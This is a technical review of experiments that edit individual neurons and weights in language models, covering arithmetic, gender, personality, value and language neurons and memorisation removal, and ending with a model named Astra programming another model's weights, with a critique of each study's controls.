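An edit can correct an answer for many reasons, but it is less likely to produce by accident the specific wrong answer that a neuron's label predicts. Arora and colleagues looked for such errors in the same Llama model with questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

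For the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They chose a constant between −4 and 4 for each group and multiplied the group's activations by it, which gave them several chances to change the model's top answer with each group. The "state" group still did not change it, even though the question was about a state. The other five groups did. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

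Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron on all 50 questions in their set. They chose neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. Its description is about the word "is" in text on state capitals. They multiplied its activation by constants from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in a majority of the questions.

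This makes the answers worse, because the question asks for the capital. It is still good evidence for the label, since a model that had reached Texas but could not take the last step would probably answer "Texas". A general disturbance would more likely produce a variety of wrong answers. The experiment doesn't compare this neuron with others of similar influence, so it doesn't show how unusual this one is.

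Making the edit permanent by scaling the neuron's output vector would also affect ordinary sentences about capitals, where the model should output the capital and not the state.

### Breaking, redirecting and correcting addition

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B give chosen wrong answers to addition problems such as "120+16=", with operands and answers below 1,000. They built on earlier findings that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron favours answers that fit a pattern, such as numbers ending in 7.

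To find the neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They kept the 320 neurons with the largest effect in the upper half of the network, about 0.14% of the neurons there. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons gave an average of 92.1% over three draws. The random neurons may have been less active on sums, but the difference in accuracy is too large for that to matter much. The model therefore needs these neurons for addition, but the experiment doesn't show what each one does.

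Du and colleagues next needed to work out which digits each neuron favours. The usual method, reading the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, matched only 66 of the 320 neurons to a pattern. They instead trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the answer from all 320 activations. It was more than 90% accurate, and they ranked the neurons by importance for each digit using the size of its weights. To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average value on sums that end in 7.

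| Aim | Neurons changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| break addition | 320 set to zero | accuracy falls from 92.0% to 0.3% |
| redirect the ones digit | top 50 per digit | 81.4% of answers move to the chosen digit |
| redirect the tens digit | top 50 per digit | 68.1% |
| redirect the hundreds digit | top 100 per digit | 39.0% |
| correct wrong ones digits | top 50 per digit | 213 of 388 errors corrected (54.9%) |

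Choosing one of the nine other digits at random would hit the target 11% of the time, so the neurons clearly have some of the roles that Du and colleagues assigned to them. However, control is uneven, with changes from a final 8 to a 7 succeeding in 99.9% of cases and changes from a final 9 to a 4 in only 21.9%. These rates count answers that fit the target pattern, so they don't measure how often the other digits stayed right. Shifting the neurons that represent the two operands as well improved five of the difficult changes by 2.4 to 13.4 points.

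The method worked less well in other models. For the ones digit, the average success rate was 49.4% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and 42.3% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. For subtraction in the 8-billion model, it was 61.4%, with 150 neurons per digit.

To make the corrections in the last row, one has to know which digit is right and activate the neurons for it. A user wouldn't have that information, and edits that raise mathematics scores have to work without it. The intervention also differs from one sum to the next, so no single change to the weights could reproduce it. Du and colleagues applied it only to errors, so the 213 corrections are not a net gain. The experiment shows that the neurons can carry the right digit to the output, but it doesn't show that editing them makes the model better at addition.

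### Arithmetic neurons with labels about presidents

Some of the neurons that control addition have labels that would mislead an editor. Arora and colleagues also traced the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses to add two numbers below 100. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7. In 99% of comparisons between a sum that ends in 7 and one that doesn't, the neuron contributes more to the sum that ends in 7. Du and colleagues independently used the neuron with the same number in Llama-3-8B to steer answers towards ending in 7.

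Its machine-written description for negative activations is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents or historical timelines. These examples end in 7, but the description doesn't mention addition. The description for positive activations is about days of the week. Arora and colleagues found that descriptions typically named numbers, dates or page ranges but left out the digit that mattered.

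Someone searching for arithmetic neurons by label would miss this neuron. Someone removing distracting historical associations might switch it off, which could make the model worse at sums ending in 7. The Bible neurons could be a similar case in reverse. If some of them process digits after a dot or colon in any kind of text, silencing them could change number comparisons whether or not the model was associating the numbers with Bible verses. Measuring addition, decimal comparison and verse recall before and after silencing the neurons would help distinguish these possibilities.

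## Editing gender, personality and language neurons in language models

An edit can also be meant to change a model's behavior, such as which pronoun it predicts after "nurse", how anxious its answers sound, or which language it answers in. Changes in its accuracy on other tasks, such as mathematics, are then side effects.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, looked for the neurons behind gender bias in language models. They distinguished gender neurons from general neurons, which many kinds of prediction depend on. Editing even a few general neurons disrupted a model's overall abilities. They explain that changing one neuron alters the input of many neurons in higher layers.

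The neuron selection combines two measures. The logit-based measure is how much a neuron's output directly changes the scores of particular words. The causal measure is how the prediction changes when the neuron is changed, including effects that pass through later neurons.

Either measure can mislead on its own. Suppose a neuron in an early layer helps to process every sentence. Silencing it disrupts the prediction after "nurse", so the bias seems to shrink and the neuron ranks highly on the causal measure. But the neuron adds almost nothing directly to the scores of "she" and "he", which suggests that it isn't specific to gender. Another neuron may directly raise the score of "she", but silencing it has little effect because later layers cancel the increase.

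Yu and Ananiadou report that in five language models their method reduced gender bias, preserved the models' original abilities, and did better than fine-tuning and earlier editing methods. Marks and colleagues' neuron edits worked poorly. They had ranked neurons only by their causal effect on gender accuracy, so their selection may have included general neurons.

A bias score can also fall because an edit has damaged the model. An edit that stops the model from using gender at all would close the gap between "she" and "he" after "the nurse said that", but it would also cause mistakes after "my brother is a nurse, and". Testing the model on sentences where the context settles the gender can reveal this damage.

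### Personality edits that damaged mathematics

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, measured the side effects of NPTI, an earlier personality-editing method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each NPTI edit raises or lowers one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), so there are ten edits. For each trait, NPTI finds about 20,000 neurons that are active more often in one direction than in the other, and changes their activations while the model generates text.

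Before editing, the model solved 75.36% of GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school math word problems. The paper reports losses of 5.16% to 66.03% across the ten edits. These must be percentage points, because all ten then match whole numbers of questions. For example, a loss of 66.03 points is 871 questions, whereas 66.03% of the 994 originally correct answers would be 656.3. The edit that lowered openness therefore reduced accuracy from 75.36% to 9.33%. The least harmful edit, which raised conscientiousness, reduced it to 70.20%.

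Accuracy fell less on factual questions than on GSM8K. Across the ten edits, it fell by an average of 5.8 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.5 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. However, the unedited model answered only 13.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. GSM8K may be more sensitive because a solution takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong.

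Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage to neurons involved in both personality and general knowledge. They plotted the model's activations on prompts describing people with high and low levels of each trait. From layer 12 onwards, the two groups formed separate clusters, and they interpret neurons in the area between the clusters as multifunctional. But each point in these plots represents a prompt, not a neuron, so the plots can't show which neurons are involved in both.

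Another of their results is better evidence that personality neurons overlap with neurons that matter for mathematics. In layer 12, 40% of the neurons had clearly different activations for high and low openness, and the average over the five traits was 29%. With so many neurons involved, it would be surprising if none of them also mattered for mathematics. But nobody has directly measured this overlap, for instance by ranking the same neurons by their effect on GSM8K.

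The new personality could also have reduced accuracy, since a model that imitates a careless person may write careless solutions. The results partly fit this explanation. Accuracy fell more when conscientiousness was lowered (29 points) than when it was raised (5 points), and more when neuroticism was raised (28 points) than when it was lowered (15 points). If personality is the cause, the loss is part of the intended behaviour, and editing different neurons could not avoid it. One could check this by prompting the unedited model to adopt the same personality and testing its mathematics. Zheng and colleagues used such prompts to compare personality and fluency, but report no GSM8K results for them.

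### Changing fewer personality neurons

DPN-LE, their own method, selects far fewer neurons. It takes 1,000 questions per trait and puts a description of a person before each one, once with a high level of the trait and once with a low level. For every neuron it compares the average activations at the end of the two kinds of prompt, m₁ for high and m₂ for low:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / σ

σ is the typical spread of the activations within each group. The method keeps a neuron if |d| is above 0.8 and the difference m₁ − m₂ is among the largest 0.5% in absolute value. To raise the trait, it adds γ · (m₁ − m₂) to the neuron's activation, where γ is the strength of the edit. To lower the trait, it subtracts the same amount. Suppose a neuron averages 1.2 on high-trait prompts and 0.4 on low-trait ones, with a spread of 0.5. Then d is 1.6, and an edit of strength 0.8 changes the activation by 0.64.

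This leaves about 1,420 neurons, spread over the upper 20 layers. The size requirement accounts for nearly all of the exclusions. In the examples the researchers checked, the requirement on d removed only 1–4% of the neurons that had met the size requirement. Neither requirement tests what a neuron does for mathematics. The selection is narrower than NPTI's, but it does not guarantee that the remaining neurons are specific to personality.

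The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points. A weighted version multiplies each neuron's change by a weight between 0.75 and 1.0, which is higher for neurons with a larger d.

| | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, trait raised | −16.0 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| GSM8K, trait lowered | −40.8 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| TriviaQA, trait raised | −5.1 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| TriviaQA, trait lowered | −6.5 | −8.2 | −5.9 |

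The improvement is largest for edits that lower a trait. Lowering openness reduced GSM8K accuracy by 5.0 points instead of 66.0. With the unweighted version, raising neuroticism still reduced accuracy by 18.8 points, and lowering extraversion reduced it by 13.2. On TriviaQA, the unweighted version reduced accuracy more than NPTI did, even though it changed about a fifteenth as many neurons.

Part of DPN-LE's improvement probably comes from a weaker edit. GPT-4o rated how strongly the edited models' text expressed each trait, and NPTI averaged 9.43 out of 10. DPN-LE averaged 9.11 with the best strength for each trait, but the researchers measured mathematics at a strength of 0.8, where DPN-LE averaged only 8.02. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same trait score before testing accuracy.

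There is also no control that changes randomly chosen neurons. If changing 20,000 random neurons by similar amounts lowered GSM8K accuracy as much as NPTI did, the number of neurons changed would explain the drop better than any overlap between personality and reasoning.

Strengthening the edit made the text less fluent and eventually weakened the trait too. As the strength increased from 0.8 to 1.2, the average trait score rose from 8.02 to 8.85, but fluency, also rated out of 10, fell from 9.85 to 8.17. At a strength of 1.5, fluency fell to 5.42 and the trait score to 8.49. Selecting 3% of neurons instead of 0.5%, at a strength of 1.0, raised the trait score by only 0.09 points and lowered fluency by 1.55 points. Describing the personality in the prompt scored 9.35 for the trait and 9.90 for fluency, so on these ratings editing neurons had no advantage over prompting.

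### Value neurons and a random control

In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a random control. They tried to make models favour one of ten basic human values, such as achievement, hedonism or benevolence.

Their method, NeVA, selects neurons by output. A linear classifier learns to recognise a value from the model's activations, which gives a direction for that value. The method then measures the angle between this direction and each neuron's output vector u. It keeps the 3% or so of neurons in the middle layers whose vectors point most nearly along the direction or against it, and changes their activations from a to a′:

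a′ = a · (1 + β · sign(a) · sign(s))

Here s is positive if u points towards the value and negative if it points away, and β is the strength. If β is 0.9 and u points towards the value, an activation of 2.0 becomes 3.8, and −2.0 becomes −0.2. If u points away, 2.0 becomes 0.2, and −2.0 becomes −3.8. In each case the neuron's contribution moves towards the value. Rescaling u in the weights could not reproduce this edit, because the multiplier depends on the sign of the activation.

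The test has 100 questions for each value. One example is whether someone should aim to become a partner at their firm or pursue a more exciting career. A language model grades answers as successes if they favour the target value and as failures if they discuss both sides. The table gives the results for the value "achievement" in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Share of neurons edited | Strength β | Answers favouring achievement | Grammatical answers |
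|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 33% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 36% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
| 3% | 1.0 | 61% | 98% |
| 4% | 0.9 | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 64% | 93% |

Stronger edits had more effect, but the last increase, from 4% to 5% of neurons, produced the intended effect in one more answer and made five more ungrammatical. With 100 answers per row, a drop from 100 to 98 grammatical answers could easily be chance (p = 0.5 in a paired comparison), but a drop to 93 probably isn't (p = 0.016). The measure covers only grammar, so it would miss grammatical text that is repetitive or irrelevant.

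When Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to an equal number of random neurons, the answers hardly differed from the unedited model's, so disturbance alone can't explain the effect on values. They did not run this control on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was their test for side effects. Averaged over the ten values, the edits lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.7% to 64.1% in Llama-3-8B and changed it by at most 0.2 points in two other models. ConVA, a method that shifts the whole activation vector, caused the same loss in Llama-3-8B, so editing individual neurons did not protect general ability any better in that model.

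The researchers also measured what they call value leakage, in which an edit for one value promotes another. They divided the unintended increase in a value by the increase from an edit aimed at that value. If an edit for achievement raises hedonism by 20 points, and an edit for hedonism raises it by 50, the ratio is 0.4. The average ratio was 0.40 for NeVA and 0.67 for ConVA.

Some leakage is likely because values are related. But in all four questions printed in the paper, agreeing with the suggestion favours the target value. If the whole test is like this, an edit that makes the model more inclined to agree, or less inclined to discuss both sides, would raise the scores for several values at once. Questions where the target value favours "no" would help distinguish a tendency to agree from a change in values.

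### Making a model answer in the right language

Llama-3-8B often answers in English when the user writes in another language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, traced this to the last few layers. The middle layers favour English words whatever the language of the prompt. Words in the user's language overtake English just before the output in successful answers, but not in failed ones.

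When the researchers replaced only the first wrong token with the one that a multilingual-tuned version of the model would have written, the share of lines in the right language rose from 39.9% to 73.3%.

To find neurons that contribute to the switch, they used a measure from earlier work by Yu and Ananiadou:

importance = log p(w | x + a·u) − log p(w | x)

Here w is the token at which the language changes, x is the layer's state without its feed-forward output, and a·u is the neuron's contribution. If adding a·u raises the probability of w from 0.10 to 0.12, the neuron's importance is log 1.2, or about 0.18.

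Nie and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons for each language, and set the chosen neurons to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language, average of 14 languages |
|---|---|
| none | 35.7% |
| most often among the important ones | 35.8% |
| highest total importance | 67.1% |
| largest fall in importance in the multilingual version | 77.8% |

The third method compares the model with its multilingual-tuned version on the same input. A neuron that promotes English in the original but not in the tuned version is a good candidate for removal, while one that matters in both probably does something more general. The comparison is another way to separate the two kinds of neuron that Yu and Ananiadou describe, but it requires a second model that already behaves correctly.

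The experiment has no random control. The first method partly makes up for this, because it also removed 100 neurons that scored as important on the measure and had almost no effect. The edit also worked on prompts from a different source than those used to choose the neurons, raising accuracy from 39.9% to about 74%. The gain varied by language, with accuracy reaching 97% in Portuguese but staying at 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean.

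To check for side effects, the researchers tested sentiment classification, where average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.2%, and XNLI, a three-way test of inference between sentences, where it fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. XNLI accuracy changed more in some languages, falling by 9 points in Vietnamese, 7 in Russian and 5 in both Arabic and Chinese, and rising by 6 in Turkish and 4 in Spanish. The unedited model scored only 37% in Russian, where guessing would give 33%, so the test could hardly detect a loss of ability there. The sentiment test covered five languages, but not Vietnamese, Russian or Arabic.

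The results after editing also don't include English. Neurons that push the output towards English could well be useful when English is the right language, and zeroing them in the stored weights would affect English users too.

### Does the model get better at tasks in that language?

A model can write in the right language and still answer incorrectly. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal et al., 2025) tested whether language neurons can raise the task accuracy of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in languages with little training data.

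One of their methods for finding these neurons measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages. It records how often the neuron is active in each language, rescales these rates to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A neuron with rescaled rates of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in three languages has an entropy of 0.39, while one that is equally active in all three has an entropy of 1.10. Low entropy therefore marks a language-specific neuron. This label is based on input and does not show whether the neuron helps the model reason or recall facts.

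In the most direct test of whether language neurons can raise accuracy, Mondal and colleagues intervened on these neurons and also tried fine-tuning only them. Neither approach improved accuracy on XNLI or on XQuAD, a question-answering test, in the target languages.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) claim the opposite for their method, Neural FOXP2. They report that it improves Llama-3-8B in Hindi and Spanish on translation, question answering, inference between sentences, and summarisation. They hypothesise that the model already has the ability but that a strong preference for English suppresses it. To measure this preference, they subtract the total probability of English tokens from that of Hindi or Spanish tokens over the first three tokens of an answer. If Hindi tokens total 0.15 and English tokens 0.80, the difference is −0.65.

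The "language neurons" are autoencoder features that meet two criteria. The feature must be more active on a sentence in the target language than on the same sentence in English, and increasing its activation must shift probability towards the target language. This is stricter than requiring low entropy, because it includes an effect on the output. However, increasing a feature's activation also replaces the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the measured shift includes reconstruction error. Comparing each result with a reconstruction in which no feature is increased would remove this error.

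The positive and negative results may both be right if the tasks are scored on different things. An English summary scores badly against a Hindi reference, however good it is, so changing only the output language can raise the score a great deal. In a test such as XNLI, the model only has to choose one of three labels, and a preference for Hindi words helps little with that. An improvement in Hindi inference would therefore be stronger evidence of better reasoning than an improvement in Hindi summaries. To remove the effect of switching language in the other tasks, one could compare scores only on the items that the unedited model already answered in Hindi.

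### Looking for side effects at three levels

A benchmark can miss serious damage if few of its questions involve what the edit changed. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues therefore looked for side effects at three levels in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026). Their edits change stored weights to try to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text.

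Given the beginning of a passage, the method picks a word in the continuation and finds neurons that contribute to it. It keeps a neuron only if the word is among the 50 that the neuron's output vector u promotes most or the 50 that it suppresses most. These words serve as a simple label for the neuron, based on its output. The method then changes u to lower the chosen word's score while altering the scores of all other words as little as possible.

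The edit can't change one word alone, because in OLMo-7B, the study's main model, the vector u has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 words. Only a fraction c of the requested change takes effect, and c differs between words. With the chosen settings, the edit multiplies a neuron's support for the word by 1 − 21c. If c is 0.02, the neuron keeps 58% of its support. If c is 0.20, the multiplier is −3.2, so a neuron that used to promote the word now strongly suppresses it.

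Side effects can appear in three places:

- **Same-target contexts** are other sentences in which the edited word is the correct next word. The researchers counted how many of these the edited model got wrong, among those that the unedited model got right.
- **Random contexts** are arbitrary positions in other texts. Here they measured how far the probabilities of all possible next words had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed.
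- **Benchmarks** show the effect on whole tasks. They used two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and questions about facts from Wikidata.

The table gives results for 634 passages, with the original weights restored after each one. A passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 attempts still reproduces it almost exactly. REVS is an earlier method that makes about 376 changes to output vectors per passage.

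| Edit | Passages still recoverable | Same-target errors | KL divergence in random contexts | Largest benchmark change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewriting u, up to 5 changes | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | −0.34 |
| rewriting u, up to 20 changes | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | −0.55 |
| zeroing neurons, up to 5 changes | 71.9% | 4.7% | 0.0015 | −0.38 |
| rewriting random neurons, up to 5 changes | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0000 | +0.01 |
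| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | −0.20 |

With up to 20 changes, the edited model failed in more than half of the other sentences that needed the same words. No benchmark score changed by more than 0.55 points, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed these failures.

Rewriting and zeroing also cause different kinds of damage. Zeroing a neuron stops it from promoting the word, whereas rewriting can make it suppress the word wherever the neuron is active. This explains why rewriting causes about four times as many same-target errors as zeroing. But zeroing also removes everything else the neuron contributes, and it changed predictions in random contexts more than three times as much as rewriting did. For a neuron with several meanings, the less harmful edit depends on which contexts matter most to the editor.

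The random control is weaker than it looks because its edits were probably much smaller, as well as being made to different neurons. Each requested change is proportional to the neuron's existing effect on the word, and a random neuron usually has little effect on it.

The same three levels would suit the other edits in this section. For a language edit, the same-target contexts are prompts that should receive an English answer. For a gender edit, they are sentences in which the context settles the gender, and for a personality edit, they could be questions about an anxious character in a story. Zheng and colleagues and Nie and colleagues tested general ability with benchmarks but did not test such contexts. Yang and colleagues' measure of value leakage comes closer because it covers the behaviours most likely to be affected.

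### Side effects that accumulate

To test the combined effect of many edits, Hakimi and colleagues made edits for 100 passages in the same copy of OLMo-7B without restoring the weights, and repeated this with the passages in three different orders. They tracked the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 16.6 before editing (lower is better).

| Method | Average increase after 50 passages | Average increase after 100 passages | Range over the three orders after 100 passages |
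|---|---|---|---|
| rewriting u, up to 5 changes per passage | 1.3 | 52.9 | 1.5 to 107.7 |
| rewriting u, up to 20 changes per passage | 3.2 | 255.2 | 8.1 to 747.4 |
| REVS | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

Tests of single edits did not reliably predict the effect of 100 edits. A single edit of up to five changes raised the logarithm of perplexity by 0.0012 on average. If the effects of 100 such edits added up, perplexity would rise by about 2.2. The actual increase depended on the order of the edits. It was 1.5 in one order, but 49.5 and 107.7 in the other two. REVS raised perplexity slightly more per single edit, but far less after 100.

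Benchmark accuracy followed the same pattern. With up to five changes per passage, no benchmark had lost more than 2.2 points on average after 50 passages. After 100, the average losses were 14.8 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on ARC-Challenge and 15.3 on the Wikidata questions. The three orders used the same passages, but the method chooses neurons afresh in the already edited model, so the edits differed. Three runs show that the result can vary greatly, but they are too few to estimate how often a collapse occurs.

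The number of changes is a poor guide to the size of an edit. After 100 passages, REVS had made many times more changes than the five-change method, but had moved the weights only about a quarter as far from their original values (3.3 compared with 13.8). The same caution applies to comparisons that emphasise how few neurons a method touches, such as the one between DPN-LE and NPTI.

The ranking of methods does not carry over to other models either. In Llama-2-7B, REVS left 14% of passages recoverable, compared with 58% for the five-change method. But a single REVS edit lowered accuracy on the Wikidata questions by 8.8 points on average, while the five-change method left it almost unchanged.

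## Language models as weight editors: the MATH-500 result and its controls

In the language-model experiments so far, people designed the procedure that selected and changed the units. In weight-space programming, people set the goal and another language model decides what to inspect and what to write. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes this approach and studies vision networks prepared for such edits.

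Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November 2026. In the post's best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The studies that followed are preprints from the same month, so other researchers have had only weeks to check them, and many of the studies' results come from a single run.

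### What Astra changed

The small model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it often repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 32,768-token limit. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, this happened in 85 of the first 96 test answers.

The researchers gave Astra a Python environment for reading and changing the weights, practice problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and up to 50 rounds of running the model. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 add to the model's state. It then changed 131,072 weights in those blocks to weaken that direction. This is the number of weights in 128 neurons' output vectors, which have 1,024 weights each in this model. The successful session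 took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

A typical edit of this kind changes an output vector u as follows:

u′ = u − λ(d · u)d

Here d is a unit vector in the unwanted direction, and λ is the strength of the edit. If u has a component of 0.6 along d, then λ = 1 removes that component and λ = 1.5 changes it to −0.3. The rest of u stays the same.

| Measure | Before | After |
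|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K accuracy | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, IFEval accuracy | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MATH-500 answers that reach the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 270M, MATH-500 accuracy | 6.8% | 7.7% at best |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) says that the settings for generating answers were the same before and after the edit.

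### How much of the gain came from finishing

Before the edit, about 7% of the MATH-500 answers finished and 7.9% were correct, so a few answers that hit the limit must have been counted as correct, probably because the model had already written down its result. After the edit, 66.9% finished. If all the correct answers were among these, 72% of the finished answers were correct.

Answers that already finished before the edit could contribute at most 7 of the 48.1 points of new accuracy, so at least 41 must come from answers that would previously have run into the limit. The edit might also have improved the model's mathematics, but these figures can be explained without that. Comparing accuracy only on questions that the model finishes both with and without the edit would help check this.

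The experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, supports the narrower reading. The model seldom got stuck in loops, and its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that Astra could remove. Its accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points.

If the edit mainly ends loops, it should be compared with other ways of ending them, such as changing how the model samples its next word, or cutting the reasoning off and asking for an answer. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite a critique by Curtis Pyke, who says the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. If so, the edit is still useful to someone who has to use the settings where the gain appears, but 40 points is a poor estimate of what it added to the model's ability.

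### Three new searches on the same model

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated other experiments from the post but relied on existing critiques for the Qwen edit. The closest thing to a replication is *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which Astra started again from the original Qwen3.5-0.8B three times and looked for its own edit each time, rather than copying the published one. The unedited model scored 8.35% in these tests, close to the earlier 7.9%.

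| Search | Change to the feed-forward block of layer 23 | Stored values changed | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | output vector of neuron 507 | 1,023 | +29.45 |
| second | a small change across all output vectors | 1,037,572 | +5.00 |
| third | a change across all output vectors | 1,981,083 | +27.30 |

All three edits helped, but none reached the 40.2 points of the original, and the weakest gained about a sixth as much as the strongest. The larger gains are too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. With 500 questions, the standard error of the 29.45-point gain is at most about 4.3 points, however the changed answers are spread over the questions.

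The first search produced an edit to a single neuron. Astra took the output directions of five words that often introduce second thoughts ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps") and averaged them. It subtracted the average for eight words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore", "So" and "Next", and scaled the result to length 1. The edit subtracts this direction d from neuron 507's output vector:

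a·u′ = a·u − a·d

Astra's working hypothesis was that d separates doubt from progress. When the neuron's activation a is 2, the edit shifts the block's output by −2d, which makes "Wait" less likely compared with "Therefore". When a is negative, the same edit favours words that express doubt, such as "Wait".

The second and third edits each work like an extra unit that responds to a pattern of activity across the whole block. For the second, Astra recorded how the neurons' activations late in a loop differed from those in the first round of checking. When this pattern appears, the edit lowers the score of "Wait". Astra also kept the edit at right angles to the output directions of digits, arithmetic signs and words such as "Therefore", so that it would not directly change their scores. The third edit responds to the pattern just before a late "Wait" and also lowers that word's score.

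All three searches ended up discouraging "Wait" in the same layer, which suggests that the meaning of the direction mattered. Whether the location mattered is less clear, since the original edit used layers 15 and 19.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the number of changed values doesn't predict the gain and that the structure of an edit matters more. But the number of values is a misleading measure of an edit's size, and the second edit may have been too weak. The first edit subtracts one vector of length 1, while the second spreads a change of total length 0.1 over the whole matrix. The second changes a thousand times as many values but moves the weights only a tenth as far. Rounding also cancelled about 72% of its changes, because they were too small for the model's 16-bit weight format.

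### Why a random edit is an important control here

Many kinds of changes may improve a model that gets stuck in a loop nine times out of ten. Any change that makes another round of checking slightly less likely gives the model a chance to finish, whether or not the editor understood why it was looping.

Some of Hu and colleagues' other results fit this possibility. An edit Astra made for instruction following also raised MATH-500 accuracy from 8.35% to 21.40%. The first mathematics edit raised accuracy on SciBench, a test of college-level science problems, by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from the edit Astra designed for SciBench. These edits changed different parts of the model, so the shared fault may explain much of the improvement, rather than the details of each edit.

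The edits might also share a mechanism, since both the instruction-following and SciBench edits changed attention head 7 of layer 15. To decide between these explanations, one could subtract random vectors of length 1 from the output vector of neuron 507, and subtract d from the output vectors of other neurons in the layer with similar activations. If subtracting random vectors also produced a gain of nearly 29 points, neither the words nor the chosen neuron would have mattered much. If random vectors failed but d worked equally well in other neurons, the meaning of the direction would matter but the choice of neuron would not.

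Hu and colleagues' final tests compare the edited model with the original, so they establish the gain but don't show which of these causes produced it. Astra ran some controls during its search, but only on practice questions.

### What people decided and what Astra decided

Hu and colleagues chose the model, the task, the practice data and the scoring. They let Astra edit the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, but not the word vectors, the final normalisation or the output matrix. Astra could make up to 50 requests to run the model and perform up to 300 analyses in Python, but it could not use gradients or optimizers.

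Within those limits, Astra chose the practice questions, looked for the fault, picked the component and calculated the new weights. It also decided which version to submit, and could return the original model unchanged. Astra had only 50 requests, but each could include many questions, several answers to each question, and both the original and edited weights. In the first mathematics search, it used 32 requests to generate answers and 18 to measure word probabilities and activations on text it supplied.

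Hu and colleagues also broadened the goal partway through some searches. The second mathematics search began with instructions to focus on loops, and they broadened its goal after 46 of the 50 requests. They did the same after 27 requests in a search on science questions and after 26 in one on medical questions. The loop-focused search produced the weakest mathematics edit, but one case is not enough to show that broad goals work better.

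IT之家 reports that, for the original MATH-500 edit, the researchers noticed the looping and Astra located its source. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes the fault as a known bug. Locating the source of a known fault is still a substantial task, but it is easier than working out what is wrong with a weak model.

### Gains and losses on seven tests

Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of search on seven tests with two model sizes. The table gives accuracy on questions that Astra never saw, with changes in percentage points. Brackets mark edits that Astra discarded, keeping the original weights instead.

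| Test | 0.8B model: before | 0.8B model: change | 9B model: before | 9B model: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 8.35% | +29.45 | 97.70% | (−0.35) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 25.25% | +4.42 | 80.05% | (+1.01) |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57% | (+0.24) | 34.57% | (−1.11) |
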